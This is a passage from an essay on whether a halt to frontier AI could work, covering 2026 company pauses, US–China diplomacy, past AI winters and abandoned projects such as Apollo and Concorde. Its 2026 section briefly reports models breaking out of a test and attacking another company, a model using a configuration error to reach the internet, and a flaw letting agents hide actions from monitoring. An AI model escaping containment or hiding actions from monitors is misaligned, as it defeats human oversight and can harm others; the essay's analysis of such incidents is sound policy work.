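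Alexander thought worrying about a world dictatorship was silly. When global treaties fail, he wrote in Astral Codex Ten, it is because countries don't sign them or because the treaties don't work. People who dislike AI might support a ban, but not one that interfered with their laptops or required their country to give up its sovereignty to the United Nations. Manheim added that most treaties do some good without achieving everything their drafters wanted, and that none so far has led to global tyranny.

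Heninger replies that an AI halt could be as undramatic as the one in American nuclear power. Tighter safety rules were enough to stop companies from starting new reactors for decades, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone who learned in 1978 that no new reactors would be started might have expected the cause to be a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state. Alexander makes a similar point about California's near-ban on new housing, which he suggests people a hundred years ago would have thought impossible without an extremely competent police state.

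Neither example involves a product that anyone could make at home in secret. The police-state argument therefore depends on how long frontier training continues to need large data centres. While it does, governments can regulate AI much as they regulate power stations. If ordinary computers become enough, governments will have to choose between mass surveillance and letting the halt collapse, and Alexander is probably right that most would let it collapse. Barnett's argument may therefore be a better reason to expect a halt to end than to expect tyranny. He partly allows for this when he says the argument can be read either as a doubt that a halt is feasible or as a warning about the harm it would do.

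Heninger doubts that a police state would be the more durable option over the very long term. To survive, it too would have to win over each new generation, at least among the country's elite. If each generation had an 80% chance of keeping a ban, the ban would have a 64% chance of lasting two generations, or about fifty years. For an even chance of lasting forty generations, or about a thousand years, it would need roughly a 98% chance in each.

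Barnett and Heninger disagree less than their rhetoric suggests about whether AI could be held back for fifty years. According to Heninger, Barnett has argued that existing institutions might do this by steadily tightening their rules, and that only a halt of something like a thousand years would need more drastic measures.

### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the theory that companies will defect from a halt when nobody can make their rivals stop too. Amodei's later call for a slowdown is consistent with the policy change, since he wants the slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

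Even so, several companies soon paused some of their work. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July and attacked another company, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is scored on its performance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause lasted two weeks and applied to the newest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while smaller-scale training continued. It said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays". Monitoring its models now required extra computing power equal to about 20% of the computing power being monitored.

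Meanwhile, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to make progress. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that he also wanted to prepare for others to develop similar systems. OpenAI was evidently planning for its rivals to continue development.

The pause OpenAI began in September was broader but shorter. After a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its defences. It had teams of AI agents try to escape its research systems, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

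OpenAI itself decided when the danger was low enough to restart. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes as of late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Parties to a halt would need better evidence than this about one another.

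These pauses, along with Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, do show that companies can stop expensive training at short notice. OpenAI did so twice within three months and remained one of the leading developers. They also show that a pause is easier to end when it responds to a specific problem. OpenAI could test whether its agents were able to reach the internet, but there is no comparable test of whether a superintelligence would be safe.

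But the pauses were too short to test whether a company would hold back while its rivals pulled ahead. METR's measure of the length of task that AI can do has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, a rival that kept working during OpenAI's 11-day pause would have lengthened the tasks its models could do by about 6%:

$$2^{11/122} \approx 1.06.$$

Over two years, the same trend would produce a 64-fold increase. The trend may not continue, but a company that stopped for two years would face a very different temptation from one that stopped for 11 days. Because the pauses were voluntary, they are also weak evidence of how a company would respond to a ban it opposed. It might comply because it had no choice, or spend heavily to get the ban repealed.

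### What governments did

The American government currently opposes the kind of agreement a global halt would need. In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump rejected global rules that could constrain AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At home, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord in September on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

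The US and Chinese governments do talk to each other about AI. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and the White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aims included exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. As of November 13, he hadn't said whether the channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

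After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also said the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

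None of this limits how capable either country's models may become. Shared testing methods and a working incident channel could help with verification later, and might make each side less likely to assume the other was cheating. The chip restrictions slow China but not American companies, so China has little reason to see them as a step towards a mutual halt. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* tentatively suggests that the two countries develop AI together so that neither needs to fear the other winning, but American policy is moving in the opposite direction.

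These positions could change. The Republicans lost ground in November's midterm elections, and the new Congress could pressure the White House through hearings and investigations. But Yun Sun, a China specialist at the Stimson Center think tank, told VOA that Trump's preferences would remain influential and that she didn't expect Beijing to reassess its policy much.

The present arrangements also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a ten-year halt they agreed now would need the support of at least one later American president.

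## Has AI research stalled before, and why?

AI research has lost much of its funding and standing more than once without anyone banning it. These periods, called AI winters, are the best historical evidence on whether AI could stall by itself. The usual account, as in Wikipedia's *AI winter*, is that there were two major winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, and several smaller setbacks, starting with machine translation in 1966. At least one historian doubts that the 1970s winter happened.

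### Machine translation

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into readable English, such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine." They had built the system to handle only a small set of sentences. The goal was to translate any Russian technical article into English that could pass for an American scientist's. The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation funded this work for about ten years.

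The agencies then asked for an outside opinion, and in April 1964 a National Academy of Sciences committee known as ALPAC began work under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hutchins (1996) reports in *ALPAC* that two members had once worked on machine translation and become disillusioned. No member was still active in the field, though several active researchers gave evidence.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) compared machines with human translators on quality, speed and cost. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its machine translations. Correcting them took slightly longer than translating from scratch and cost more. In one test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than those who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000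 Russian words for corrected machine output and $33 for outside human translators. About 500 translators were looking for work through the government's employment service, which had no full-time vacancies for them.

The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but it recommended supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science. Some readers of the draft feared that funders would cut this too, so Pierce added a figure of $2.5–3 million a year. The committee estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years, or $2 million a year, which was less than it was now recommending for basic research on language.

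Hutchins thinks the much-quoted figure of $20 million for American spending on machine translation research is too high, and puts it nearer $12–13 million. The higher figure includes $1.4 million for linguistic research that had little to do with translation, and military grants that were probably spent largely on computer equipment.

He also shows that the decline began before the report appeared. Government-funded projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. Two other university projects continued into the 1970s, and the German company Siemens revived one of them in 1978. But the report convinced other scientists and the public that machine translation was hopeless, and for years researchers kept quiet about their interest in it.

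Estimates of how long recovery took depend on whether they measure research or funding. Hutchins, in *Machine Translation over Fifty Years*, says American research virtually ended for more than a decade. His 1996 article says substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years, but the signs of official interest it mentions date from around 1992, which would make the gap about 25 years. Meanwhile, researchers in Europe and Japan continued to make progress.

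### The Lighthill report

British AI had even fewer funders. The Science Research Council paid for most university science, and in the early 1970s it was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research. A group at the University of Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, for an independent opinion.

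Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in *Lighthill Report*, set out his survey and other scientists' comments on it. Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines that replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters.
- **C, computer-based studies of the nervous system:** models that help biologists and psychologists understand brains.
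- **B, the bridge between them:** mainly building robots that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job.

Lighthill thought researchers in automation and brain modelling had clear aims and had made respectable progress, though less than people had expected. But he saw little connection between the two areas, so AI could be a single field only if the work meant to bridge them was worth doing. He reported a widespread feeling that this work had been the most disappointing of the three. Without it, he saw no reason to fund automation and brain research together. His argument therefore threatened AI as a separate field more than it threatened individual projects. Among the successes he listed were programs that infer a chemical's structure from laboratory measurements, the kind of work that led to the commercial boom of the 1980s.

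The ALPAC report had test results and prices, whereas Lighthill offered what he called a "highly personal view" after two months of reading and talking to researchers. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers. McCarthy had an obvious interest in defending AI, but this was a fair criticism of a report that would influence a whole field's funding.

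Historians also doubt that Lighthill was as independent as he seemed. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), which draws on Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), the council was worried about costs and gave him fairly strong guidance about what it expected. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, saying the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh.

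The report caused a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, according to an overview later published with it. AI research continued on a smaller scale. The next attempt at a major programme came in September 1982, when a review meeting recommended work that became part of the Alvey Programme, a British government plan for advanced computing.

### American military money

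In the United States, most of the money came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Department of Defense. It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford. Its managers chose groups they knew, without a formal competition, and didn't require them to produce anything specific. One manager came to ARPA from a contractor near MIT, gave MIT a great deal of money and later joined its faculty.

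Congress ended this arrangement during the Vietnam War because it worried about military influence over universities, and it required military research money to go to work with a direct military purpose. Haigh dates the law to 1973, although Congress passed the best-known restriction of this kind, the Mansfield Amendment, in 1969. ARPA became DARPA, with a "D" for "Defense", in 1972. Researchers then had to show how their work would help the armed forces, and the money came with more conditions.

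This change hit AI even though no committee had judged the field a failure. But the field's leaders had made themselves vulnerable by promising too much. In 1960 Herbert Simon, another of the founders, wrote that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to do any job in an organisation. By the 1970s researchers understood better why this was unlikely. Many of their programs searched through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten choices at each step, a program that plans ten steps ahead faces ten billion possible plans.

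Some researchers moved to work that was easier to justify. Peter Hart had helped build a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. When ARPA's money for robots ran out, he turned to a program that gave advice on geology. The agency did not fund AI on a large scale again until 1983, about ten years after the cuts.

### Did the first winter happen?

Haigh argues that the elite laboratories' troubles have given people a false picture of AI in the 1970s. Researchers at MIT and Stanford wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches, so historians know most about the places that depended most on ARPA funding. For a wider view, he counted the members of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists. It had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, and 3,500 by mid-1978, an average growth of about 23% a year. The society as a whole grew by less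 than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

He also searched a large collection of English books and found that use of the term "artificial intelligence" grew through the 1970s. That growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age. He doubts that the Lighthill report caused an international collapse in funding, because it came out when American science policy was changing anyway.

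These figures are good evidence against a general flight from AI, but they don't measure money or results. Anyone curious could join SIGART, so its membership could grow by thousands even while a laboratory lost half its budget. Haigh calls his counts a first step. He has shown that the 1970s winter was narrower than people usually say, and largely confined to British funding and a few American laboratories, but he hasn't shown that AI systems improved quickly in those years.

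### The crash of the late 1980s

In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh accepts that a severe winter followed the boom of the 1980s. That boom was in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote "if this, then that" rules, and loaded them into a program that could combine them. When the program gave a wrong answer on a test case, the engineer traced the rules it had used and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the method's best-known promoter, claimed that a few hundred good rules could match a professional's judgement.

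The most famous example was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to work out how to assemble each customer's order. It began with 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups rushed to sell similar systems, and others built Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run AI's main programming language at the time, Lisp. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) studied several of these companies, including the Lisp machine makers Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc.

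Governments added to the boom. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and communicate in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that the United States would lose the computer industry to Japan, as it had lost television manufacturing, unless the government invested heavily in expert systems. Britain's Alvey Programme and a European research scheme followed. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress military applications, including self-driving vehicles. DARPA assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert reasoning would work on a large scale once computers became more powerful.

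In 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale warned a conference that excessive expectations for AI could end in disaster. He described a worst case five years ahead, in which Strategic Computing had failed, Japan had given up, every start-up had gone bankrupt and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people were already calling this an "AI winter".

Much of the prediction came true. The market for Lisp machines collapsed around 1987, as cheaper general-purpose computers became fast enough to run the same programs. Companies that had bought expert systems to reduce their need for experts had to hire more experts to keep the rules up to date. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, far less than the savings DEC claimed. But DEC was a large company with one of the best applications anyone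 had found, and few other companies could justify the expense.

DARPA dropped its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, four years after Strategic Computing began. The programme's speech recognition research had gone well, but other projects disappointed, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. DARPA's own leaders made this judgement and moved the computing money to high-performance numerical calculation. McDermott's prediction was less accurate for Japan, whose project ran until 1992, although its specialised machines never found much of a market.

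Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Haigh's later article *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM. Universities kept their AI courses and most of their established staff, but grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers. The slump was not worldwide, as AI funding and publications in South Korea rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

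### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

Neural networks were out of favour for even longer. They date from the earliest days of AI. Frank Rosenblatt built the best-known early one, the Mark I Perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. It passed images from a 400-pixel camera through 512 adjustable weights to produce eight outputs. Training changed the weights until the outputs fitted the examples.

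In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do. A simple case shows the problem. Suppose a unit has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, and should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. It switches on when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are its weights and $\theta$ is its threshold. To give the right answer for all four combinations of inputs, it would need

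$$0 \leq \theta, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \leq \theta.$$

But if both weights are greater than $\theta$, their sum is greater than $2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, the sum is also greater than $\theta$. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

An extra layer solves the problem. One unit can detect whether at least one input is 1, another can detect whether both are, and a third can switch on only when the first is on and the second is off. But networks with several layers were hard to train, because there was no established way to work out which weights had caused an error. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) calls this a "reverse salient", a part of a technology that lags and holds back the rest.

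In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran rejects the story, later told by AI researchers, that everyone had to abandon neural networks because Minsky and Papert had proved the networks could make no further progress. He argues that researchers could reasonably interpret the mathematics in several ways, and that the harsh interpretation won because a rival approach, symbolic AI, was becoming established. Its supporters, who had computers manipulate symbols according to logical rules, needed to justify their claim to money and authority. Olazaran notes that people rewrote the official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

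Papert, who co-wrote the book, also thought money mattered. He retold the episode as an ironic fairy tale about two sister sciences, one modelled on the brain and the other on computer programs (Papert, 1988). In the version on Daily Papert, *One AI or Many?*, the programming sister grows jealous when "Lord DARPA" arrives with his riches, and sends Minsky and Papert to kill her rival. Papert was joking and had a reputation to protect, but his story supports Olazaran's view that the dispute was partly about funding.

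Neural networks became hard to defend once they had lost the dispute. Rosenblatt had died in 1971. Haigh found that Elaine Rich's widely used 1983 textbook dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences, saying that nobody had made it work. Students who learned AI from such books had little reason to try. Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical sociology of neural network research*, treats this as a general feature of scientific disputes, in which the losing side finds it harder and harder to make its case sound plausible.

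The work continued under other names, with engineers studying "pattern recognition" and psychologists using networks to model the mind. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers using back-propagation, which works backwards from an error to find how much each weight contributed to it. Hinton soon moved to Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile defence, and made Canada a centre for this research. By 1996 a neural network from Bell Labs was reading cheques for banks. Even so, neural networks, from which nearly all of today's frontier AI descends, remained marginal until the 2010s, more than forty years after *Perceptrons*.

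### How a field loses its credibility

These episodes began in similar circumstances. Haigh argues that early AI was so exposed to changes in government policy because a few well-connected laboratories did most of the prominent work, needed expensive computers, and had almost nothing to sell, so their income depended on persuading a few officials that a great success was near.

An essay in Technology's Stories on the booms and busts of AI borrows from linguistics the point that a promise commits the person who makes it. When early AI researchers promised results by a certain time, they gave their funders a date on which to check. They also raised hopes with demonstrations that worked only under special conditions. The Georgetown computer translated sentences selected for the occasion. SHRDLU, an admired 1971 program, could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks, but its creator, Terry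 Winograd, later said that he had carefully scripted its best-known conversation. Pierce had warned in 1966 that work with miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive".

Then a respected outsider judged the field and gave funders a reason to leave, though this step is less essential than people often think. Some translation projects had lost their money before ALPAC reported, and the Science Research Council may have known what it wanted before it hired Lighthill. No comparable report preceded the American cuts of the 1970s or the crash of 1987. A negative review seems to matter most for what happens next, because people outside the field take the question as settled.

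The cuts then made the judgement harder to overturn, because without grants, young researchers chose other subjects, leaving fewer people who could have produced better results. Commercial failures can have the same effect. Senator observes in *Implications for AI Research* that AI busts have hurt research funding as well as private investment, even though commercial hopes drove the booms.

A field can recover if it finds supporters who don't share the general opinion of it. IBM studied speech recognition in the 1970s because it wanted new uses for its large computers. Its researchers gave up writing grammatical rules and instead trained statistical models on text, including 100 million words of legal documents from the company's antitrust case. In the late 1980s they applied similar methods to translation, with great success. IBM didn't call the speech work AI, so AI's poor reputation did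 it little harm.

A field is better protected from a winter when its products are useful. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, and start-ups close to universities sold both. But companies struggled to maintain expert systems, whereas they could make databases work and kept paying for them. So hype alone doesn't cause a winter, and developers with many paying customers, like today's, are less exposed than the laboratories of 1973.

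Progress was slow partly because the field had lost credibility, but also because computers weren't powerful enough. In 1984 an IBM system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. Training neural networks also required large amounts of computing power and data. With better funding, researchers might have developed back-propagation for wide use some years earlier, but they couldn't have built anything like a modern language model on the computers of 1975.

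### Were these periods of stagnation?

| What declined | Began | Recovered | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government money for machine translation | 1966 | Around 1992 | About 25 years |
| British support for AI | 1973 | 1982 | About 9 years |
| Large-scale DARPA support for AI | Around 1973 | 1983 | About 10 years |
| Attendance at AI conferences | 1986 | Early 2010s | About 25 years |
| Interest in neural networks | 1969 | Late 1980s, and fully in the 2010s | Nearly 20 years, then over 40 |

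Several of the declines in the table lasted longer than a decade, but they were declines in money, interest and attendance. AI capabilities kept improving in each of these periods. Researchers in the 1970s developed expert systems and statistical speech recognition. After the crash of the 1980s, Judea Pearl gave computers a systematic way to reason with uncertain evidence, and by the end of the 1990s an ordinary personal computer could take dictation.

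AI research continued through all of these episodes. Congress restricted what the military could pay for, but anyone else was free to fund the work. The winters slowed work on approaches that had lost favour and led researchers to move from symbolic AI to statistics and later to neural networks. Companies kept using many of the old rule-based programs under the name "business logic".

Individual lines of research have come closer to stagnation than AI as a whole. Fully automatic translation made little progress in the United States for at least ten years after 1966, and neural networks made little in mainstream computer science between 1969 and the mid-1980s, though people elsewhere kept working on both. Simon's promise that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation was nowhere near fulfilled in 1985, but this doesn't show that AI had stagnated for decades, because AI can improve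 a great deal without getting close to that goal.

These recoveries also depended on computers getting cheaper, which happened whether or not AI was in favour. ALPAC noted in 1966 that the computer industry had paid for its own machines and that language research had contributed very little to their development. During AI's winters, customers with no interest in AI kept paying for faster computers, which AI researchers could use when funders returned.

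## What do abandoned programmes such as Apollo show?

Unlike AI during its winters, some large technologies had no outside customers to keep them improving. They depended on one or two budgets, and progress stopped for decades when the people who controlled those budgets lost interest, even where no law forbade the work.

### The Moon after December 1972

Apollo, the American programme that landed twelve astronauts on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972, began losing its money before it had landed anyone. NASA, the American space agency, received about 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966. Its share had fallen to about 1% by 1975 and is now below 0.4%. The federal government currently spends about $7 trillion a year, so restoring the 1966 share would cost

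$$0.044 \times \$7 \text{ trillion} \approx \$310 \text{ billion a year},$$

or roughly twelve times what NASA gets.

In 1968 NASA decided to build no Saturn V rockets beyond the fifteen it had ordered. In January 1970 it cancelled one Moon landing to free a rocket for a space station, and that September it cancelled two more. The September cut saved only about $40 million that year, because contractors had already built most of the hardware. NASA cancelled these missions even though the programme had already cost about $25 billion.

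The US government, Apollo's only customer, had already got what it wanted. In 1962 President Kennedy privately told the head of NASA that he wasn't that interested in space. He wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and once the first crew had done so, later landings could add little. Two later presidents announced plans to return to the Moon. Congress wouldn't pay for the first, which George H. W. Bush proposed in 1989, and the Obama administration moved to cancel the second in 2010, when it was over budget and behind schedule.

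In April 2026, people flew to the Moon for the first time since Apollo, after a gap of more than 53 years. The four Artemis II astronauts passed around the far side without landing. They travelled 252,756 miles from Earth, farther than anyone before them, according to Prothom Alo's *Artemis II astronauts safely back on Earth after trip around moon*.

The next mission, in 2027, will stay in Earth orbit to practise docking with new landers. NASA then plans to put two people on the Moon in early 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *After Artemis II, here's what's next for NASA's return to the moon*, 2026). In November, NASA's leaders were still presenting plans to speed up the programme (Deal, *NASA Shares Plans to Accelerate Artemis, Return to Moon*, 2026). Outside experts doubt the 2028 date (Geo News, *NASA Artemis III explained*, 2026). Even if NASA meets it, more than 55 years will have passed between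 crewed landings.

Rivalry explains the revival better than cheaper flights do. NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four Artemis launches would cost $4.1 billion, at least as much as a late Apollo mission after adjusting for inflation. China aims to land its own astronauts on the Moon by 2030. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, defended dropping a planned station in lunar orbit by saying that its crew would probably be looking down at another country's astronauts on the surface.

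Other space technology improved a lot in those decades. Probes reached the outer planets, crews lived on space stations for months at a time, and companies learned to land and reuse rockets. Only the ability to send people beyond Earth orbit stalled, and nobody except governments wanted to pay for that.

### Concorde's two customers

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound. They expected to share development costs of £150–170 million, but the total was more than £1 billion. Airlines took out options on more than 70 aircraft, but after Pan Am and TWA backed out in January 1973, nearly all the others did too. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, bought any, and 14 aircraft entered service.

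Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. It also made a sonic boom, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which ruled out many profitable routes. This makes Concorde a less clear example than Apollo of a technology that stopped without a ban. But Concorde could still legally fly across the Atlantic, and even there only two airlines wanted it, on very generous terms from their governments. Congress had already stopped funding the American rival in 1971, which ended it, and the Soviet counterpart carried passengers for only seven months.

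A Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, and demand for air travel fell after the attacks of September 2001. Concorde also needed its own spare parts and specialist engineers, and their cost was spread over only about a dozen aircraft. British Airways and Air France retired it in 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. In January 2025 a start-up, Boom Supersonic, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound, and that June President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land.

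Aircraft makers kept improving ordinary airliners, but they made them quieter and more economical rather than faster, because airlines would pay for that and most passengers preferred a cheap ticket to a fast flight. AI could stall in a similar way. Companies might spend ten years making today's abilities cheaper because few customers would pay for greater ones.

### A collider that moved abroad

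The Superconducting Super Collider was to be an underground ring in Texas, 87 kilometres around, in which physicists would smash protons together at 40 trillion electronvolts, about twenty times the energy of the most powerful collider at the time. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion in 1993. Most of the foreign contributions that the government had counted on never came. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after about $2 billion had been spent and more than 20 kilometres of tunnel had been dug.

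Luck played some part in this. The International Space Station, another expensive project competing for money from the same Congress, survived a House of Representatives vote that June by 216 to 215.

Many of the physicists took their work to CERN, a laboratory near Geneva that European states fund jointly under a treaty. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994 and saved money by building it in an existing tunnel. The United States contributed $531 million. The first collisions came in 2009, and in 2012 the collider's teams announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists would also have looked for with the Texan machine.

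When Congress cancelled a planned collider 33 years ago, physicists probably lost about a decade in the search for the Higgs boson. CERN's collider reaches only 13.6 TeV, and nobody has yet built one as powerful as the cancelled collider would have been. Something similar could happen if the United States, or its largest companies, stopped funding AI. Researchers elsewhere would probably continue, but perhaps with much smaller computers.

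### The fusion plan of 1976

Fusion power would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan with five levels of funding. With the most money, a demonstration reactor would run by 1990. The next three levels would delay it to 1993, 1998 and 2005. The lowest level, which kept spending roughly flat, would never lead to one.

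Actual spending rose for a few years, then in the 1980s fell below even the lowest path, as oil got cheaper and the energy crisis faded. In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a demonstration plant around the turn of the century, but later budgets didn't fund it. In 1986 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California finished a fusion machine that had cost $372 million, but the government shut it down at once and no scientist ever ran an experiment on it.

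The 1976 plan can't prove that fusion lacked only money, though supporters of fusion often cite it as proof. The officials who wrote it ran the programme and wanted a larger budget, and nobody then knew how hard it would be to control the hot gas inside a reactor. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, has had seven members paying for it since 2006 but isn't scheduled to run on full fusion fuel until 2039. So the plan's dates were probably too optimistic even for the levels of funding it asked for.

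Fusion nevertheless nearly stagnated by one important measure. In 1997 the JET machine in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a ratio of about 0.67, and no other machine that confines its fuel with magnets beat that ratio for more than 25 years. The breakthrough came in December 2022 at the National Ignition Facility, which the US government funds mainly for nuclear weapons research. It got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. Private investors have also put billions of dollars into fusion companies, so the field no longer depends only on energy ministries.

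### Can people forget how to make something?

A programme is harder to restart if the people who knew how to run it have gone. The plans for the Saturn V survive on microfilm, despite the popular story that NASA lost them. But workers had adjusted each of the rocket's main engines by hand, and when engineers took a surviving engine apart around 2012, they found details that the drawings didn't show.

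The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that even the atomic bomb could be partly forgotten in this way. Textbooks preserve explicit knowledge, which people can write down. Tacit knowledge is what people can do but can't fully explain, such as riding a bicycle, and they usually have to learn it from someone who has it or by trial and error. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that if nobody designed nuclear weapons for about two generations, this tacit knowledge might vanish, and a country that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent much of it.

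The paper's first evidence is that the original designers badly misjudged the job. MacKenzie reprints the paper in *Knowing Machines* (1996), where he writes that Robert Oppenheimer thought three experienced physicists and about three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems, but less than three years later his laboratory at Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff. Most of the basic physics was known by 1943, but nobody knew how to cast explosives without cracks or set off all the detonators at the same instant.

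The second piece of evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it. Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet designers still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, though several British scientists had worked on the original project. These times overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war.

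The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. Designers insisted that computer programs couldn't replace judgement. Some recalled that confidence in the programs grew when the United States stopped testing between 1958 and 1961, especially as senior staff left. A later test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons, which suggests that people may not notice they have lost a skill until they try to use it.

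The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers in 1995. Suppose it had 40, that 5% left each year and that nobody replaced them. The number remaining would be

$$40 \times 0.95^{20} \approx 14 \text{ after 20 years}, \qquad 40 \times 0.95^{40} \approx 5 \text{ after 40 years.}$$

The 5% is invented, but it shows why a gap of two generations is much worse than a gap of one.

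MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that anyone starting again would know that the bomb works, which the first designers didn't. A new team could also learn related skills from civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons, and might find a simpler route to a crude device. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that besides waiting for experts to retire, a country would have to dismantle the materials and institutions that support its weapons and change what the weapons mean to people.

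### The trouble with Fogbank

The United States had a small, accidental test of this idea when it needed more Fogbank, a secret material last made in the 1980s, for its W76 submarine warheads. By 2000 the agency responsible, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The NNSA had also dismantled the factory, except for a pilot plant, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors.

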